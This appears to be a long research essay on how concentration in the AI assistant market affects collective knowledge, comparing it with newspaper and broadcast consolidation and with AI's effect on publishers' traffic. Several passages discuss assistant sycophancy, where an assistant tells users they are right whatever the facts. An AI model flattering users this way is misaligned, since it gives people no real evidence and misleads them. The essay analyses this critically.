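*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number of sources to nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

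All nine models agreed on 319 of the items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02%.

Kohli estimates that people are more independent than this, with ten human judges worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sets of questions. But the comparison is biased toward people, because the study counted the most common choice of 100 human judges as the right answer. A mistake that most people made would therefore have counted as correct. Many of the questions were also ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

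Switching to another company's assistant may help less than it seems to. The two models with the most similar errors in Kohli's study were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have different makers. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these mixed pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, versus 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the choice of specific models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

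Even the effective number of sources can understate the risk that all of them are wrong at once. Suppose three sources, A, B and C, face four kinds of question that come up equally often. All three are wrong on the first kind, and only A, only B and only C are wrong on the second, third and fourth. Each source is wrong half the time, and no pair is correlated, so the effective number is three, as it would be if the sources were independent. Yet all three are wrong on 25% of the questions, twice the 12.5% expected from independent sources.

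Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a pattern like this in 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while an estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, a few errors in the answer key would change the result. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always chose the right answer, perhaps because one of 67 models will usually do so by luck. When Chen removed the answer options, all 67 models failed the same 12.7% of the questions. In such cases, a user who compared every model's answer would still not find the right one.

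These studies tested models rather than complete assistants, and adding a search tool could raise or lower the correlation. An assistant that looks up a date doesn't depend on what its model learned in training, but assistants that read the same web page will repeat that page's mistakes.

### When it helps to try different things

Agreement can also stop a community from discovering something better. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* simulates scientists who choose between methods, share results with some colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. In some conditions, the community is more likely to settle on the better method if its members see fewer of one another's results.

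Suppose a standard treatment is known to cure 50% of patients, and a new one cures 60%, though nobody knows that yet. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on one patient, and by bad luck only four patients recover (the chance of four or fewer recoveries is 17%). If every doctor sees all ten results, they all go back to the standard treatment, and no one collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

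If the doctors instead sit in a circle and each sees only her own result and those of her two neighbors, at least one will see two or more recoveries among three patients, no matter which four patients recover. She keeps using the new treatment, and her later results can persuade the others to return to it. The drawback is that good news also travels slowly around the circle. Zollman found the same tradeoff between reliability and speed in his simulations.

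An assistant that gives every doctor the same summary of the evidence puts them all in the first situation. But other philosophers who studied such models found that the benefit of sharing less depends on conditions such as how hard the options are to tell apart, so the models don't show that people should generally share less. Some consider limiting communication poor advice for real communities.

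A shared source can do harm even without bad luck. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, both firms will rationally choose the algorithm even though both would do better if neither used it.

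For example, suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 points to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With a standard model of ranking errors, each firm can expect the following:

| Choice of ranking | Expected value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 1.242 each |
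| One uses the algorithm | 1.277 for that firm, 1.229 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 each |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does. Once both have switched, each gets 1.236 instead of 1.242. The firm that hires second must now take the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate ranking might have put a better candidate first.

The loss in this example is only half a percent, and later work suggests that such losses are usually modest when firms are free to choose. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

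The model also doesn't carry over directly to learning facts, because people can share a true belief without losing anything, while only one firm can hire a given person. The model does fit situations where duplicated effort is wasteful. If a thousand graduate students ask an assistant for a promising research topic and get the same ten suggestions, each suggestion may be better than what the student would have thought of alone, but the group explores much less.

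Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, regard this failure to explore as perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm. A system could sometimes recommend uncertain options to learn more about them. But no one wants to buy a car that is probably second best to give future customers better information, and a company that wants to please its users has little reason to recommend that they do.

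### The case for a common source

Hedden and Raghavan nonetheless think that critics have exaggerated the dangers of relying on a single algorithm, partly because the alternative is rarely a set of independent judges. People share a culture, read the same things and have the same biases. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so a candidate whom one manager underrates for her accent can expect the same from others. We should therefore compare the errors an assistant spreads with those people would share anyway. If most people in a town already believe a medical myth, an assistant that is right about it introduces disagreement.

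Their other main reason is that a single system can combine many sources. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. The firms did worst when they all used one ordinary algorithm, better when each had its own, and best when they shared an algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates.

The same is true of facts. If five independent assistants are each right 80% of the time, a person who asks one of them gets 80% of her answers right. If she asks all five and goes with the majority, she gets 94% right, but few people would take that trouble. One assistant that did this for them would give everyone answers that were right 94% of the time. Its users would all share the same mistakes, but each would hold far fewer false beliefs than before.

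Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether such pooling is practical, since collecting and maintaining several separate bodies of information is expensive. Assistants that search the web already do something similar on a small scale. How much this helps depends on whether the pages they find are independent, because five news sites that rewrote the same press release count as only one source.

A common source can also give people the same facts to argue from. Two neighbors who disagree about whether crime is rising will struggle to discuss what to do about it. If both ask an assistant and get the correct figures, they agree on something true and can go on to argue about policing. Even people who use different assistants can end up with the same facts, as they would have with the monastery story in NPR's test. If they had read different partisan websites instead, they might have come away with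 opposite beliefs.

Giving everyone the same answers spreads true beliefs only if those answers are right. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect well-calibrated AI systems to improve collective decisions, and warn that poorly aligned ones could cause "epistemic drift." Their argument is about the future, and nobody seems to have measured whether assistants have made people's factual beliefs more alike so far.

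If AI assistants become more personalized, two people who ask the same question may get less similar answers than they do now. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, note that developers are trying to tailor answers to each user's profile, and they expect future systems to remember a person's history and preferences for long periods.

More varied answers are not necessarily more independent. Suppose an assistant misreads a study as showing that a supplement prevents colds. It might tell a runner that the supplement will protect her training schedule and a teacher that it will help him through the winter term. A test of wording would score these answers as diverse, but both contain the same false claim.

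Sycophancy would also make answers more varied, since believers in the supplement and doubters would each be told they were right. But a fully sycophantic assistant would agree with users whether or not they were right, so its answers would give neither group any evidence about the supplement.

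## Comparison with the consolidation of newspapers and broadcasting

People worried about a few companies controlling what the public learns long before AI assistants existed. Over the twentieth century, most American cities lost all but one of their daily newspapers, and large companies bought papers, radio stations and television stations across the country. Economists and political scientists have measured how this affected the news, and their findings are more mixed than the usual warnings suggest. Their evidence is useful here because a few companies also supply most of the market for AI assistants.

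### Chains, wire services and station groups

A newspaper pays its reporters the same whether it sells 1,000 copies or 100,000, so the larger of two papers in a town can spend less per copy. It also attracts more advertising, which made up about 80% of American newspapers' revenue according to *What's Fit To Print* (George, 2001). The smaller paper often closes, leaving the town with one. *Newspaper competition in Australia* (Campbell, Long and Predavec, 2025) reports that ten million Australians live in a city without competing print papers. The country's largest publisher, News Corp, went from more than 200 titles in 2016 to 19.

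Chains grew by buying papers in many towns and sharing costs among them. In 1985, 70% of the American dailies that changed hands were independent. By 1996 fewer than 10% were, and chains were mostly trading papers with one another to build regional groups.

Most dailies are small. Macmillan's *The Business and Ownership of Newspapers*, a textbook chapter, counts about 1,200 American dailies with circulations under 50,000. These papers can't keep a correspondent in every capital, so they buy reports from wire services, agencies that supply the same story to many outlets. The Associated Press, the best-known American wire service, began in 1846, when New York papers agreed to share the cost of gathering distant news. Readers of two competing papers might therefore read identical accounts of a foreign war.

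Radio consolidated later and much faster. Federal rules had limited a company to three or four stations in a local market and 40 nationwide. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed the national limit and raised the local one to between five and eight, depending on market size. Television groups also grew, and by 2016 five companies controlled 37% of America's local TV stations, according to *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant* (Andrews, 2019).

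### Why one owner may offer more variety

Fewer owners can mean more choice. Suppose 900 people in a town will listen only to pop music and 200 only to jazz. Three stations with separate owners will all play pop, because a third of the pop audience (300 people) is larger than the whole jazz audience. Someone who owned all three would gain no listeners by running a second pop station, so she could put one station on pop and one on jazz, and reach all 1,100 listeners.

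She might also close the third station, and in other cases closing stations reduces variety. Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, show that a merger can increase or reduce variety, using a model in which listeners' tastes lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1. People listen longer the closer a station is to their own taste. With one set of costs, two rival stations both settle at the midpoint, where each earns a profit of 0.075. A single owner would move them to ¼ and ¾, which raises the profit per station to about 0.138 and puts most listeners closer to a station. With different costs, three rivals spread out at ⅕, ½ and ⅘, while a single owner closes the middle station and moves the others toward the center, leaving listeners with two kinds of station instead of three.

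Berry and Waldfogel compared 243 American radio markets in 1993 and 1997 to find out which effect was stronger. The 1996 Act had raised the limits most in the largest markets, so if consolidation affected variety, variety should have changed most there.

| Stations received in 1993 | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
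| 30 or more | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |

The largest markets lost the most owners and gained the fewest stations, but they gained the most formats (types of programming, such as country or classical). Berry and Waldfogel conclude that consolidation reduced the number of new stations without reducing variety. Their evidence that consolidation increased the total number of formats is weaker, since the effect disappears in some versions of the analysis.

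A count of formats also makes small differences look large. Fourteen of the 30 most-played songs on rock stations were also among the top 30 on alternative stations, yet rock and alternative count as two formats. *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (Sweeting, 2010) found that companies that bought competing music stations made them less alike, and that the stations' combined audience grew. But the stations became more like those of other companies, so overall variety in the market did not increase.

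Newspapers show a similar pattern. George (2007) counted the subjects to which papers in 207 American markets assigned reporters and editors in 1993 and 1999. Markets that lost an owner typically lost about one newspaper too, but they gained about four subjects, compared with an average of 33 per market in 1993. Readership did not fall. When she merged similar subjects into about 50 broad categories, the gain shrank to about one, so much of it may have come from more specific job titles rather than new subjects. Still, she found no sign that consolidation reduced the range of subjects.

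None of these studies measured whether the news was true, or whether a reader could find a second opinion about it. A company that owns a pop station and a jazz station can broadcast the same false bulletin on both. Likewise, an AI company could sell one assistant to doctors and another to students, each with its own manner and specialty, but run both on the same model. Users would have more products to choose from but no additional check on the model's mistakes.

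### What owners do to the news

Owners can also change what an outlet reports. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, whose work Andrews describes, studied the Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owned 191 local TV stations, more than any other company. In September 2017 Sinclair bought a smaller company whose stations included ten with their own newscasts. Martin and McCrain compared transcripts from those ten stations and their local competitors before and after the sale. The competitors covered the same towns in the same months, so a hurricane or a scandal in Washington should have affected coverage at both sets of stations alike.

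After Sinclair bought them, stations gave about three percentage points more of their airtime to national politics, a rise of roughly a quarter, mostly by cutting local politics. Their language also moved to the right, by about as much as a typical station differs from the average. Viewers do not seem to have wanted the change, since its estimated effect on the audience was negative, though too small to distinguish from zero. But Sinclair could save money by producing a national segment once and running it on all its stations.

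Sinclair may not be typical. Other station groups have changed local coverage in different directions after buying stations. In an earlier study of American newspapers, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found no detectable effect of a paper's owner on its slant, which seemed to follow the politics of the paper's readers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) argue in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* that competition is good at limiting bias that comes from owners or governments, but less dependable at limiting bias that the audience wants.

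A model by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat illustrates the case of governments. Suppose a government would pay up to 100 to suppress a story, and a newspaper would earn 30 by being the only one to print it. The government can silence a monopoly newspaper for 30. If there are three newspapers, it has to pay each of them 30, because any one of them could otherwise print the story alone. The total is 90, which the government is still willing to pay. With four newspapers, the total is 120, which is more than it will pay, so the story is published.

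Having several independent news outlets has sometimes made it harder to suppress a story. In 1971 the Nixon administration got a court order to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The source took them to the *Washington Post*, which printed more. In 2004 CBS held back photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib at a general's request. It broadcast them once it learned that the *New Yorker* was about to publish some.

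Bias that comes from the audience is harder to correct. If readers knowingly prefer a newspaper that leaves out bad news about their party, a rival gains nothing by exposing the omission, and having more papers may only help each reader find one that never contradicts her. But some readers choose a like-minded paper because they think it is more accurate. Competition helps them, because they may leave once a rival shows that it isn't.

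Both kinds of bias occur in assistants. Bias that comes from the company owner's instructions is like Sinclair's segments, and competition should reduce it. Sycophancy is more like the slant of a partisan paper. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, five competing companies may produce more sycophancy than one would.

### Three laboratories instead of one

Most of the crime laboratories that Koppl studied face no competition, and Goldman found the results alarming. Reviews had found that mistaken and fraudulent forensic evidence was a major cause of wrongful convictions, perhaps the leading one. One scientist falsified results for 15 years, and another faked more than 100 autopsies.

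In Koppl's game, the senders represent laboratories and the receiver represents a jury. Having three senders cut the error rate by two-thirds. *Epistemics for Forensics* (2008) contrasts "monopoly epistemics," in which one person reports what the truth is, with "democratic epistemics," in which several independent people do.

Extra reports can let the receiver outvote a bad one, and they can discourage senders from giving bad ones. Voting reduces errors by a smaller proportion when each sender is wrong more often. If three senders are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, a cut of 72%. If each is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, a cut of 28%. So when bias is common, most of any large improvement has to come from senders changing their behavior or from the receiver treating disagreement as a warning.

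Having more senders does not guarantee that receivers learn the full truth. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) reports a later experiment on a different game. Receivers could in theory have learned everything from several senders with interests of their own, but they usually learned only part of it, and some senders exaggerated.

The receiver in the experiment heard from all three senders, so the result doesn't show that merely having three big AI assistants is better than having one. A person who asks only ChatGPT is in the position of a jury with one laboratory, however many rivals ChatGPT has. She benefits directly from the rivals only if she asks them too, and the benefit is smaller when the assistants make the same mistakes, as rival models often do.

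Goldman adds the condition that the laboratories should not see one another's reports, because a laboratory that knows what the others found can go along with them. Similarly, if someone who wants a second opinion pastes one assistant's answer into another and asks whether it is right, the second assistant may agree because it has seen the first answer. She will learn more by asking the second assistant only the original question.

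### How concentrated the market for assistants is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of all the companies' squared market shares. If one company has the whole market, the index is 1. If four companies have a quarter each, it is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index, in this case four.

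The marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion web and app sessions in September 2026, out of about 76 billion for six chatbots. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives ChatGPT's share but not, in the same estimate, a figure for each of the others. That hardly matters, because ChatGPT's share determines most of the index:

ChatGPT's part = 0.81² = 0.656

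The other five chatbots have 19% between them. The index is lowest if they share it equally, with 3.8% each:

0.656 + 5 × 0.038² = 0.656 + 0.007 = 0.663

It is highest if one of them has nearly all of it:

0.656 + 0.19² = 0.656 + 0.036 = 0.692

So the index is between 0.66 and 0.69 whatever the other shares are. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18.

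| Market | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average US radio market, 1993 | 0.127 | 7.9 |
| Average US radio market, 1997 | 0.210 | 4.8 |
| Six chatbots by sessions, September 2026 | 0.66 to 0.69 | About 1.5 |

By this measure, chatbots are far more concentrated than local radio was after the merger wave that alarmed its critics. Other counts show less concentration. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT. With a share just under 50%, ChatGPT alone contributes about 0.25 to the index. The total would range from about 0.25 if its rivals were all tiny to about 0.5 if it had only one. The market would still be highly concentrated, but it might have the equivalent of two to four equal companies instead of one and a half.

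Part of the gap may come from what each count includes. Someone who opens ChatGPT nine times a week and Gemini once adds nine sessions to ChatGPT's count and one to Gemini's, but only one user to each. Graphite's figures cover chatbots' own sites and apps, so they presumably leave out people who read the AI summaries above Google's search results. Counting those readers would make Google's share of AI answers much larger.

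The market also differs by subject. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (locaihost_data, 2026), a blog post that uses data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, reports that ChatGPT sends 83.5% of the visitors that a typical university site gets from chatbots, but only 39.6% of those that news sites get. These figures count only people who click a link, and some assistants show more links than others, but they suggest that people with questions about the news use a wider range of assistants than the overall figures imply.

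Gentzkow and Shapiro think the Herfindahl index is a poor measure of competition in news, because a tiny outlet can inform everyone. When it looked as if the *New York Times* might not print the Pentagon Papers, its executive editor threatened to publish them in a small paper he owned, the *Vineyard Gazette*. Larger papers would almost certainly have picked up the story. For the same reason, the *Boston Globe* and the *Los Angeles Times* compete to inform people even though hardly anyone chooses between them.

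Assistants mostly lack this advantage. If a small assistant gives one person a true answer that ChatGPT gets wrong, ChatGPT's users don't hear about it. Market share is therefore more informative for assistants than for newspapers, since each company's mistakes stay with its own users.

### Owners and governments

The clearest examples of an owner's influence on an assistant involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorized change and started publishing Grok's instructions. In July, soon after the company told it not to shy away from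 politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI withdrew that instruction and apologized.

Sinclair had to buy stations, replace managers and distribute segments to change what its viewers saw. At xAI, someone could change answers for every user within hours by editing a few sentences. According to the company, two of these changes did not come from the owner. Concentration makes such edits more serious, because the same edit to ChatGPT would reach many more people, whether an owner, an employee or an intruder made it.

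Companies mostly influence answers in less dramatic ways, which may be well meant. For example, Google switched its AI to listing links for many voting questions, and that choice applied to everyone who used it.

Governments also influence chatbots' answers. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values," which may explain the Chinese chatbots' refusals in NewsGuard's audit. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The American order is much narrower than the Chinese rules because it covers what the government buys, not what the public may use. But a company that wants federal contracts might find it simplest to adjust the model it sells to everyone.

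In Besley and Prat's model, such pressure fails when there are enough companies, because one will print the story and then everyone will know. That last step is weak for assistants, because a government that persuades the company with 81% of sessions to leave something out keeps it from most users' answers, even if every other assistant includes it. The press still provides protection, since assistants with web search can find what newspapers have printed.

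Downloadable models offer some protection that broadcasting never had, because outsiders can retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Most people, however, use the assistant that the original company runs.

### Readers, advertisers and reporters

People can switch assistants far more easily than residents of a one-paper town could find another paper. The market also seems to be opening up. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI search had been basically one product, ChatGPT, a year earlier, but that this is no longer so, according to Similarweb. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still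 using it after six months, up from 25%. More than half had left, so the website does not lock people in. Retention may have risen because Claude improved, because leaving became harder as assistants stored more about their users, or both.

Easy switching pushes a company to improve only if users notice what is wrong. A radio listener knows at once when a station plays music she dislikes, but a user who doesn't notice a wrong date in a confident paragraph has no reason to switch assistants. Flattery may even give users a reason to stay.

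Advertising paid for most newspapers and nearly all commercial radio, and companies are now adding it to AI assistants. It could make the assistants' answers more or less truthful. In Besley and Prat's model, the more a paper can earn from readers and advertisers by printing a story, the more a government has to pay to suppress it. A company with a large advertising income can therefore more easily stay independent of the state, but it may be less independent of its advertisers. If a mattress company pays for space below answers about back pain, the assistant's owner has a reason to leave out the finding that an expensive mattress makes no difference. Auditors could check for this bias by asking the same questions about companies that advertise and companies that don't.

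The comparison is weakest on local reporting. Sinclair's stations cut local politics because one national segment could serve every market. An assistant serves every town with one model, but it can still answer a question about a council meeting if an outlet published a story about it online. Gentzkow and Shapiro asked mayors' offices in 40 American cities how many news outlets regularly attended their press conferences. The offices typically reported four or five in the smallest cities and around ten in the larger ones. Assistants attend none, so a town gains no reporting when another AI company enters the market. It loses some only if assistants take away the income of the outlets that attend.

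A newspaper's slant is easier to see than an assistant's, because all its readers get the same pages and its rivals read them too. In 2018 a video showing dozens of Sinclair anchors side by side, reading the same script, spread widely online. In 2004, when bloggers showed that CBS had based a report about President Bush on a forged memo, its competitors covered the story and CBS apologized. Conversations with assistants are private and differ from user to user. People caught Grok's changes quickly partly because many of its replies are public on X. A subtler slant in private answers could last much longer.

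Published instructions help, but they reveal only part of what shapes an answer. A company can also slant answers through training, by choosing the text or by rewarding some answers over others. Detecting this slant requires asking many test questions, repeatedly and from different accounts.

The closest historical parallel to shared training data is wire copy. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that new competitors add little if they all have the same sources or reprint the same wire stories. Companies that build models draw on much the same public web pages, so five assistants may repeat the same mistake, as five newspapers would if they printed the same faulty Associated Press report. But newspapers usually print the agency's name at the top of a wire story, so a reader who sees it in two papers knows that both stories came from one source. An assistant answering from memory normally can't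 show its user where a claim came from. Sharing sources can also help, as it did when wire services gave small papers far better foreign news than they could have produced alone.

### Which remedies carry over

Limits on ownership are the traditional remedy for media concentration, but they fit assistants badly. Radio rules capped the number of stations a company could own, while ChatGPT's dominance comes from a single product that people chose. Before 1996, the rules also generally limited one owner's stations to 25% of listeners in larger markets. A similar cap on ChatGPT would force most of its users to switch to assistants they like less and that may be less accurate. Antitrust authorities could more sensibly stop large AI companies from buying rivals, or from paying phone makers to install their assistant as the only default. Even then, the radio studies suggest that more owners may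 not mean more variety.

Another approach is to open up the sources that competitors need. The Associated Press used to let its members keep local rivals from joining. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against those restrictions because the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources." A similar rule for AI might require publishers or large companies that license collections of text to offer those collections to small developers on equal terms. This would make it easier to start a new assistant, but more assistants would then learn from the same text, so the new ones would not add much independent evidence.

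A public AI assistant, like a public broadcaster, would not need advertisers or have to keep people talking. The BBC has a reputation for being especially informative. But Gentzkow and Shapiro cite research showing that countries with more state control of the media tend to have less press freedom and worse health, though this does not prove that state control is the cause. They also cite evidence that Swedes became better informed about politics when private television ended a public monopoly. Governments are most tempted to interfere in a crisis, when accurate news matters most. A public assistant therefore seems more promising as one choice among several than as a replacement for the rest. Switzerland took a step in this direction in September 2025, when its public universities released an open language model called Apertus, along with its training data and methods, so outsiders can check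 how they built it.

Requiring balance is riskier. Under the Fairness Doctrine, an American broadcaster that aired one side of a controversy had to make time for the others. Many stations responded by avoiding controversy, and Gentzkow and Shapiro cite research arguing that the rule sharply reduced political discussion on radio. An AI company facing the same rule could comply most easily by having its assistant decline political questions, as several already do with some of them. The rule would also make people less well informed on questions that have a known answer, because the assistant would have to give equal time to a false one.

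Disclosure practices carry over to AI assistants more easily. Newspapers label advertisements, and broadcasters say who paid for a political commercial. AI companies could mark paid content inside answers, publish their assistants' instructions and keep a dated record of changes, as Wikipedia does for its articles. European law already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Few users would read these disclosures, but journalists and researchers would, and they could provide some of the scrutiny that rival newspapers gave one another.

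A remedy proposed for crime laboratories could also work for assistants, even if one company keeps most of the market. Koppl proposed having several laboratories examine the same evidence, whoever owned them. Similarly, a hospital or an election office that relies on an assistant could send a random sample of its questions to a second system and to a human expert, without showing either one the first answer. The developer would not know which answers would be checked, so it would have a reason to make all of them accurate. Checking one question in 50 would cost little, and it would also give the hospital its own estimate of how often the assistant is wrong about the questions its staff ask.

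## What happens to the sources that assistants draw on

Assistants depend on outlets that send reporters to council meetings and other events. If people read an assistant's answer instead of the original story, the outlet may lose the income that paid for the reporting. An assistant can therefore spread more true beliefs this year but fewer later, and a single measurement with Goldman's formula would miss the loss.

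Suppose a town's newspaper publishes the answers to 80 of the 100 questions that interest residents each year. Residents who search for themselves find half of those answers, so each gains 40 true beliefs. With an assistant that draws on the paper, they find three-quarters, so each gains 60. But the paper loses readers and advertisers, lays off half its reporters and publishes only 40 answers in the second year. Residents still find three-quarters of the answers through the assistant, but each now gains only 30 true beliefs, compared with the 40 they would have gained again without it.

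Over the two years, residents with the assistant are still ahead, by 90 true beliefs to 80. If the newspaper never recovers, their lead disappears by the end of the third year, and from then on their total is lower. If the newspaper had lost less than a third of its output, residents with the assistant would have been better off every year. The result depends on how much the sources lose and how much of that loss assistants cause.

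### How often people click through

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original news source. Only 4% said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These are shares of all respondents, and only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 gives 44%, so close to half of the people who use chatbots for news say they usually click through. (Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.)

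The 19% and 17% also include people who never get news that way, so they can't be compared with the 44%. If 40% of respondents used search engines for news, for example, the 19% would be 48% of those users, about the same rate as for chatbots. The 4% is easy to misread. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts it right after a figure for active users, though the article describes it correctly.

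People may misremember or exaggerate how often they click. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People visited another website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. This doesn't contradict the survey, because many ChatGPT sessions are for tasks like drafting a letter, and people who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news. But it suggests that ChatGPT sends websites far fewer visitors than Google does for the same amount of use. ChatGPT's search tool was new at the time. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting a search volume one-fifth of Google's.

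### Publishers' traffic

Google sent 40% fewer readers to hundreds of publishers in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The fall was twice as steep as the previous year's. One large publisher reported a similar drop, according to *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026).

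UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, leading it to cut 21% of its staff. These figures don't show how much of the loss AI caused. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Google introduced AI Overviews across the United States only in May 2024, so some of the fall may have come earlier or from other causes, such as changes in how Google ranks pages.

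In a randomized experiment, Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid the AI summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 unpaid links on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose summary was hidden, a reduction of 38%. Agarwal (2026) later revised the figure to 39.8%. The two groups made about the same number of searches, so people did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

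Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches. If those searches would otherwise have led to as many clicks as the rest, the summaries reduced total clicks on unpaid results by about 16% (0.42 × 0.38). That is well below Chartbeat's 40%, and Google was already showing summaries at the start of the year Chartbeat measured. Either the summaries hurt news publishers more than the average website, or much of the publishers' loss had other causes, which could include people asking a chatbot instead of searching.

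Removing the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with their searches. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take traffic from publishers without measurably benefiting users. But satisfaction is a poor guide to what people learned, so the experiment does not show whether the summaries gave people more true beliefs in the short run.

The evidence that chatbots replace searches is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that after households started using ChatGPT, their use of ordinary search engines rose briefly, then fell by about 39% of its earlier level within 20 to 30 weeks, compared with households that started later. But households chose when to start, so something else may have changed at the same time. In February 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search tool to people without an account, on a date that households did not choose. Among existing users, the change had no detectable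 overall effect on ordinary searches, although households that had searched little before cut their searches by 36%.

There is much less evidence on whether publishers now do less reporting. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao, 2025) found that editorial and content-production jobs made up a growing share of publishers' new job postings. This doesn't suggest that publishers were replacing their writers with AI, but the share could grow even if the total number of jobs shrank.

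### Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites

The best estimate of how AI search summaries affect visits to Wikipedia comes from Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. They compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and in French. The German and French articles serve as baselines because Google did not start showing AI Overviews by default in the European Union until 2025. From May to December 2024, visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to each baseline, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

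Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole fall in traffic came from Americans, their visits dropped by about 12% to 14%. The comparison rules out causes that affected all three languages equally, but not causes specific to English speakers, who might have taken up ChatGPT faster, for example. Google disputes the measure of visits, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

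Wikipedia carries no advertising, so it loses little money directly when people visit less. The greater danger is that fewer readers become editors. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views compared with other articles after ChatGPT's release. They also seemed to get fewer edits, but the evidence was inconclusive. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight decline in views of some scientific categories in late 2024 but could not establish whether AI caused it.

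AI summaries can also help a source. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research finding that Reddit communities got more comments, from more people, after exposure to AI Overviews. Google's summaries often link to Reddit, and people go there partly to talk to one another, which a summary can't replace.

The clearest decline is on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The number of questions posted there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, according to research summarized in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026). The researchers compared Stack Overflow with similar sites and with regions that had limited access to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT probably caused much of the fall.

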